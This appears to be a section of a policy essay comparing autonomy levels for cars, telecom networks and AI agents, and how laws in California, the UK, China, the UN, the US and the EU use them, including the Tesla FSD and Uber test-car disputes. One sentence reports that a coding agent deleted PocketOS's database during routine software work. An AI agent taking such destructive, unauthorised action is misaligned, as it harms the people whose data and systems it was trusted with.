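A rating for a narrow task can be quite informative. The Australian operator NBN Co has a validated score of 4.0 for handling a single weather condition that bends radio signals and weakens wireless broadband. According to Telecoms Tech News, the system finds the cause, applies a fix and can reverse it, normally without human intervention. Readers can tell roughly what could go wrong from that description, but not from the phrase "a Level 4 network".

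Rating each task separately fixes the averaging problem, because network A would have to list core routing at Level 5. ETSI's method already produces a score for every sub-task as well as an overall rating, so an operator could publish the separate scores without further assessment. But these scores don't show how far a failure could spread. Core routing in network A and energy reports in network B would both appear as Level 5, and a reader would need to know how networks work to see that only core routing could cause a national outage.

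Long lists also defeat the purpose of having levels. SAE calls its levels a "useful short-hand that saves considerable time and effort". Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told SAE International that the committee tries to keep the standard at a high "Constitution" level and leaves the details to other groups. The ITU's troubleshooting example needs 15 scores, and troubleshooting is one of 13 kinds of work in the ITU method. If the others needed as many, a full assessment would contain 195 scores for one type of service. The method has so many parameters that it includes a process for automating the assessment.

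A useful test is whether a detail could change a reader's mind about which of two systems is more dangerous. The mass of the truck passes this test, and the exact score for cleaning up data probably doesn't. By that standard, a short profile could consist of the level, the domain, the reach and the reversibility. For some of the invented systems in this section, it would look like this:

| System | Level | Domain | Reach of one error | Reversibility |
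|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus shuttle | SAE 4 | One campus route, up to 11 mph | People in or near a 3,600 kg vehicle | None for injuries |
| Motorway truck | SAE 4 | Motorways, up to 56 mph | Several vehicles, hit by 36,000 kg | None for injuries |
| Core routing, network A | Telecom 5 | The whole core network | Every customer | Staff can restore the settings but not missed emergency calls |
| Energy reports, network B | Telecom 5 | Internal reports | Readers of one report | Full |
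| Invoice agent with final payments | Feng and colleagues' 5 | One company's invoices | About $2,000 per invoice | None |

Reversibility is the same for both vehicles, so a profile for cars could leave it out or replace it with how quickly the vehicle can stop. Drone regulators already use criteria similar to the domain and reach columns when they apply SORA to a flight.

Researchers have proposed other short profiles for AI. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, suggests that regulators classify AI systems using an index of complexity, autonomy and predictability. All four versions of the invoice agent would probably score the same on it, because they differ only in what they can open, pay and undo. The index may work better for its stated purpose, deciding who is responsible when an adaptive system causes harm. The profile by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel comes closer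 to measuring reach, since it includes how strongly an agent can affect its environment.

A profile of level, domain, reach and reversibility would mostly describe how bad an error could be, not how often errors happen. A well-tested truck and a badly tested one would have identical profiles, so a buyer would still need incident rates. 3GPP has considered separate "key effectiveness indicators" for networks, such as a cut in average repair time from three hours to 30 minutes, but its examples measure the benefits of automation and not the harm when it goes wrong.

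Reach also takes more work to establish than a level, because someone would have to test the agent's permissions and retest them whenever they change. Companies might understate their systems' reach, just as operators may overstate their autonomy levels.

Some pairs of profiles would have no clear order. One agent might be able to lose $1 million that the company could probably recover, while another might be able to lose $50,000 that the company could not recover. People who want a ranking would be tempted to score the four entries and average them, but averaging would bring back the problem of network A.

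Researchers could test whether a profile with several entries predicts incidents and their severity better than a single autonomy level does. If incident rates and severity varied as much among systems with the same profile as among systems with the same level, the extra entries would not be improving predictions.

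## What happens when law adopts the levels

Lawmakers had to regulate automated cars before anyone knew which way of describing them best predicts crashes, and some borrowed the SAE levels. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) that it takes its definitions from SAE's J3016 because J3016 is the leading standard for driving automation and state law already uses it.

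Levels suit a law about who is responsible for the driving. They are less suitable for a law about danger, because two equally dangerous cars can have different levels and so fall under very different rules.

### The boundary between Levels 2 and 3

In California, a car counts as an "autonomous vehicle" from Level 3 upward. Under the 2026 rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the manufacturer of such a car has duties that the maker of a Level 2 car does not:

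- It needs one permit to test the car with a driver, another to test it without one, and a third to deploy it.
- It must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.
- It must describe its safety case, including its software testing, cybersecurity and response to incidents.
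- During testing, it must report mileage, system failures and hard braking.
- Police can send it a notice if the car appears to break a traffic law while driving itself.

For vehicles above Level 2, the duties also depend on other signs of risk, such as weight, speed and place. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 test miles because their uses are less complex, and driverless heavy trucks must stay off most local roads with limits of 25 mph or less. A company must also apply to change its driverless testing permit before raising a vehicle's top speed by more than 15 mph or moving into a new area. These rules don't apply to a Level 2 car, whatever its weight or speed and wherever it drives.

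Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies use identical software that makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million miles. One company is developing a Level 4 taxi, and its trained test drivers miss 1% of the errors. The other sells the software as a Level 2 feature, and its customers miss 5%. The taxi company needs a permit with 10 uncaught errors per million miles, while the company selling the Level 2 feature has 50 and needs no permit. Critics call this the "Level 2 loophole".

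### Tesla's software in California

The best-known dispute over this boundary concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). In 2020, Tesla gave a beta version to a small group of customers and told the DMV that it was a Level 2 feature. By September 2021, there were about 2,000 testers. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman argued in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021) that Tesla had chosen the wrong level:

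1. Under J3016, a feature's level depends on what its designers intend the finished product to do. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver supervises it.
2. Tesla described its system as "designed to be able to conduct short and long distance trips" with no action from the person in the driver's seat.
3. At Level 2, that person has to watch the road and respond to it, so the description fits Level 4.
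4. Tesla called its customers beta testers and selected them, as a company would when testing a prototype.

If users of the finished product had to handle the fallback, the feature would be Level 3, which California also regulates. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, Widen and Koopman urged state transport departments across the country to classify the beta as Level 3 or 4.

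The second step is the easiest to dispute. Tesla also said in its description that unsupervised use would have to wait until the system was far more reliable than human drivers. Tesla could therefore reply that it designed the current feature for supervision and that a future driverless version would be a different feature with its own level. That reply was weak when Tesla was recruiting beta testers but is stronger now that it has sold supervised driving for years, although the company still hopes to remove the supervisor.

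The DMV disagreed with Widen and Koopman. techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter* quotes a letter from the department's director, Steve Gordon, explaining why. After several demonstrations and advice from experts at the University of California, Berkeley, the DMV concluded that FSD beta was Level 2. In a November 2020 demonstration, the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own". Gordon added that Tesla would need permits if the feature came to meet the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle.

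The DMV judged FSD by what the car could do, whereas Widen and Koopman judged it by what Tesla was trying to build. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2021) calls these the functional level and the aspirational level. He argued that FSD functioned as driver assistance but that Tesla aspired to make it an automated driving system. He thought California should apply its testing rules to FSD, because a prototype that could already drive safely by itself would not need a test driver.

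Smith also differed from Widen and Koopman on which rules Tesla was breaking. State law let a manufacturer designate other people as test drivers, and Smith thought the selected customers qualified. Widen and Koopman had relied on the DMV's regulations, under which a designee drives the manufacturer's vehicles. The customers were driving their own cars, so their use counted as deployment, and Tesla did not appear to have applied for a deployment permit.

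Tesla has since defended the boundary in filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services. Tesla (2026) agreed with Lyft, a ride-hailing company, that Level 2 cars should stay outside the commission's autonomous vehicle programs because the state's vehicle code does not classify them as autonomous. Tesla also said that drivers are seven times less likely to have an accident with FSD engaged, and that it does not oppose reasonable regulations.

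Tesla's first argument is correct if FSD is Level 2, but that was the point in dispute. The safety argument can't settle the level either, because a Level 2 feature that never crashed would still be Level 2. That argument could be a good reason for lighter rules if its figure were reliable. In an earlier filing, Tesla compared one crash per 6.36 million miles for its cars with a national average of one per 702,000 miles. That comparison does not adjust for road type, and neither did the older Autopilot figures that Goodall examined.

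The classification affects paying passengers too. In its first months in California, Tesla completed more than 40,000 rides, and drivers used FSD at some point in almost all of them. According to another Tesla filing, all these cars operated at Level 2, with a person in the driver's seat who had to be ready to take control. In Austin, however, NHTSA treats Tesla's robotaxis as ADS. Tesla can therefore sell automated rides under two legal categories, depending on the role it gives the person in the car.

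### The same sentence as evidence for both sides

The DMV did act against Tesla, but over its advertising. It filed accusations against the company's manufacturer and dealer licenses in November 2023, and an administrative judge heard the case in July 2025. The department explains in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading because cars with these features could not, and still cannot, operate as autonomous vehicles. Tesla now calls the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

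The DMV objected to Tesla's sentence about trips with no action from the driver, among other statements. Widen and Koopman had used that sentence to show that Tesla was designing a Level 4 system, while the DMV used it to show that Tesla was exaggerating what a Level 2 system could do. Both could be right, since a company can advertise a product it has not finished. Widen and Koopman had already pointed out that if Tesla denied intending to build a Level 3 or 4 car, it would be admitting that the name was misleading.

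California's 2026 rules move closer to their position. The definition of an autonomous vehicle now includes one "designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3 to 5, and a test vehicle keeps that status even with a person on board to monitor it. The DMV doesn't have to accept the manufacturer's label and can use demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage to decide whether a vehicle qualifies.

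Those rules could still leave FSD out. Another sentence in the DMV's definition requires the vehicle to be "capable of operating without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person. Tesla could argue that its supervised product lacks that capability and quote the DMV's own advertising case in support. The result would depend on whether the DMV gave more weight to the product's design goal or its present capability.

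### The Uber test car

Uber had tried a similar argument in 2016, when it tested self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. It said the cars were not autonomous because they needed constant human monitoring. Smith pointed out that, by this reasoning, California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver would not apply to any car. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona.

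In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a phone.

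The car was designed as a prototype for a driverless taxi, which made it Level 4, but it depended on a supervising driver, much like a Level 2 car. Someone might conclude from the intended level alone that the operator had no duty to watch the road. If they instead considered only how the car operated, they might treat the death as an ordinary driver's mistake and overlook how Uber ran its tests.

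The safety board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had kept the Volvo's built-in emergency braking off while its own system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. Both decisions removed a possible defense against the crash without changing the car's SAE level.

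Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator and the company had each failed at a different job, so a clearer autonomy level would not have settled who was to blame.

### A British test with no numbers

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes safety part of its test for whether a vehicle is self-driving. The Act contains no numbered levels, although Interface describes British law as using "levels of autonomy". Under the test, the manufacturer must intend a feature to let the vehicle travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

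Interface is right that responsibility in the UK Act follows control, but the Act and J3016 treat an unsupervised car that drives badly differently. The car would fail the Act's test. Under J3016, an incompetent Level 4 car is still Level 4, so a law that relied on the level alone would put it in the same category as a competent one.

A vehicle that passes also needs government authorization. A company then takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for most driving offenses while the feature is in control. If the feature can prompt that person to take over, it must give them enough time and deal safely with a failure to respond.

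An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. Goudkamp explains in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that the insurer pays for damage that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. A victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The 2018 Act originally applied to vehicles that the transport minister had listed as able to drive themselves safely in at least some situations.

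The Act avoids numbered levels, but it was still unclear whether it covered Level 3 vehicles. A minister told Parliament in 2018 that it did not. Yet under the Act, a vehicle is driving itself if nobody is controlling it and it "does not need to be monitored", which describes a Level 3 car that lets its driver look away. In April 2021, the government announced that cars with a Level 3 lane-keeping system could qualify.

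The British approach also depends on someone deciding what counts as safe. Under the 2024 Act, the government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Goudkamp suggests comparing a vehicle's accident rate with that of conventional vehicles. That would work for Waymo, which publishes its mileage, but a new company would have driven few miles when it applied, so the authorities would have to rely on simulations, track tests and other indirect evidence.

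### China's draft law

In August 2026, China's legislature gave a first reading to a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the manufacturer or importer must handle traffic violations that occur while a car's autonomous-driving function is on. Ordinary rules apply when the function is off or the car has only driver assistance. The draft also sets conditions for using autonomous vehicles on public roads and deals with their insurance.

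Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, interprets this as moving liability to the carmaker at Level 3, in line with SAE's levels. But the rule as Xinhua describes it contains no level number, and Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) reports that the draft defines "autonomous driving" and "assisted driving". The line between those two terms would probably still fall between Levels 2 and 3. Handling a traffic violation is also a narrower duty than paying for every injury in a crash.

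Where the law draws the line between Level 2 and Level 3 matters because far more cars fall below it than above it. According to government figures cited by Xinhua, Level 2 features had reached 70.5% of passenger vehicles in 2026, while the first Level 3 cars had only begun operating in designated areas. Most drivers who use automation would therefore remain responsible for how the car behaves.

The rule also gives carmakers a reason to stay at Level 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature causes 10,000 traffic violations a year, each with a $50 fine. At Level 3, the manufacturer would face $500,000 in fines. If it sold nearly the same software as Level 2, with an instruction to keep watching the road, its customers would pay the fines instead. Manufacturers might still choose Level 3, because drivers would pay more for a car that lets them look away.

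### United Nations rules

Many countries, including European Union members, approve car systems under United Nations regulations before manufacturers can sell them. Regulation 171 sets requirements for driver assistance at Level 2, and Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature.

Regulation 157 requires the car to start a minimum risk maneuver that brings it to a stop if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. SAE's definition of Level 3 has no such requirement, so a system that switched off after ten seconds could be Level 3 under J3016 but could not be approved under Regulation 157. The car must also check that the driver is available to take over.

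Under Regulation 171, the driver stays responsible, and the car must monitor the driver's attention and give a warning when it lapses. A manufacturer can avoid California's testing permits by calling its system Level 2, but it still needs approval under Regulation 171. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's FSD Supervised under this regulation in April 2026, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). The authority kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was.

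European regulators also objected to the name "Full Self-Driving". In October 2026, Tesla renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany criticized the old name as misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). The US name did not change. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) links the decision to Tesla's efforts to win European approval.

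A newer global rule, which a UN working party endorsed in draft in January 2026, covers automated driving systems in general instead of one feature such as lane keeping. It relies on a safety case, tests, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring once vehicles are on the road. The rule still covers only systems that take over the whole driving task, but doing so is not enough for approval.

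### US federal proposals

US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which were written for vehicles with human drivers. NHTSA is removing requirements that make no sense without a driver and plans to add requirements for how automated vehicles behave.

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Claims Journal that the change is for vehicles that no human will ever operate, which would still have to meet the same performance requirements. A Level 4 car that its owner can also drive would still need its pedal. The person's role is the right basis for this rule because a brake pedal is useless without someone to press it.

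The planned behavior rules would depend more directly on evidence. NHTSA intends to identify "behavioral competencies" and create tests to measure them, and it hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's term. Morrison wants the standards to be objective enough for a manufacturer to know for certain whether its vehicle complies. A test of stopping for school buses, for example, could reveal a weakness that is not apparent from the vehicle's level or average crash rate. Companies might train their cars to pass the tests, so the agency would need to vary them.

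Congress is also considering the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would set federal safety standards for automated vehicles and strengthen NHTSA's authority, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

These legal designs differ most in whether safety matters for entering the category or only afterward:

| Rule | What falls into the category | What the category triggers | Where evidence of safety matters |
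|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2026 | Vehicles capable of or designed for SAE Levels 3 to 5 | Permits, test miles, a safety case and reports | When the company applies for a permit, not when the DMV classifies the vehicle |
| China, 2026 draft | Vehicles with the autonomous-driving function on | The manufacturer or importer handles traffic violations | In separate conditions for road use |
| UK, 2024 Act | Vehicles that pass the self-driving test and receive authorization | A company answers for the driving, and the user gains immunity | In the test itself |
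| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | An automatic stop and checks on the driver's availability | In the approval |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance | Monitoring of the driver's attention | In the approval |
| US brake pedal proposal | Vehicles that no human will operate | No need for a manual pedal | In braking performance, which every car must meet |

### Telecom networks and AI agents

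Telecom regulators have avoided the boundary problem by basing their rules on what happens to customers. An operator must report an outage even if it describes its network as Level 2. But these rules take effect only after customers have lost service, while California can demand a safety case before a car carries anyone.

The European Union's AI Act, the most important law for AI, defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but it doesn't number those levels or assign duties to them. Most of its duties depend on how a system is used. The Act bans some uses and treats others, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit, as high-risk. It sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

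The Act imposes few or no requirements on an agent that sorts holiday photos overnight without supervision, but many on a program that only ranks job applicants for a recruiter, including risk management and human oversight. Autonomy matters within the high-risk class, where oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The European Commission must also consider how independently a system acts when deciding whether to add a new high-risk use.

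Classifying by use creates its own boundary problem, because the same general-purpose office agent could both draft emails and rank job applicants. It can also overlook which systems an agent can access and change. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing routine software work, which is not normally a high-risk use.

Singapore comes closer to addressing reach. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI, which companies are not legally required to follow. Under the framework, organizations should assess an agent's risks before using it, based on factors such as its access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether its actions are reversible, and how autonomous it is. They should then restrict its tools and permissions, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. Because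 autonomy is only one of several factors, the holiday photo agent need not have the same controls as an agent that makes payments.

Researchers and think tanks have made most of the proposals to attach legal duties to numbered agent levels, including Interface's liability scale. Interface also recommends mandatory logs of what agents decide, and insurance that pays victims promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. Neither would need a scale. Logs would help investigators work out how much control the user really had, which a level assigned in advance can't show.

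A law based on agent levels would probably have a larger loophole than the one for cars. A carmaker that wants to stay at Level 2 must at least keep a driver in the seat. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a developer could move an agent from Level 5 to Level 4 by adding an approval button, which users could press without reading what they were approving. If strict duties began at Level 5, the button would save the developer money even if it prevented no harm.

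### The case for levels in law

The best argument for levels is that people need to know their duties before something goes wrong. Suppose a driver reads an email while a Level 3 feature handles a traffic jam, and the car hits the one in front. If the law makes the manufacturer responsible for Level 3 driving, the driver knows that reading is allowed, the manufacturer knows to budget for such crashes, and the victim knows who owes compensation. Without a clear rule, they might spend years arguing over who was in control.

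Interface adds that clear liability gives developers a reason to build better controls, since whoever pays for the harm gains most from preventing it. Shared definitions also let a manufacturer use one description of a feature everywhere it sells the same car, and they save legislators from having to invent their own terms for steering, monitoring and fallback.

These benefits come from settling who does what, so they don't require levels to track risk. But a level is a poor basis for deciding which vehicles need testing, because a supervised prototype used by a customer may need more testing than a finished driverless car.

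A law that cites a technical standard can also fall out of date, because engineers can revise the standard faster than legislators can revise the law. California's 2026 rules cite the April 2021 edition of J3016, and work on its replacement has been under way since 2023. Smith noted in 2021 that California's regulations still cited an older version of J3016, which lacked the sentence about supervised prototypes. That sentence, found in the newer version, was the clearest support for applying the testing rules to Tesla.

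Legislators can also get clear lines without using levels. Under Britain's 2018 Act, a vehicle was legally automated if and only if the minister had listed it. Goudkamp points out that this appeared to hold even if the minister had listed it by mistake, and that a vehicle able to drive itself would not count until it was listed. An insurer could look up a car's status in minutes. This certainty came from a public decision about each vehicle, in which officials had to consider whether it could drive safely.
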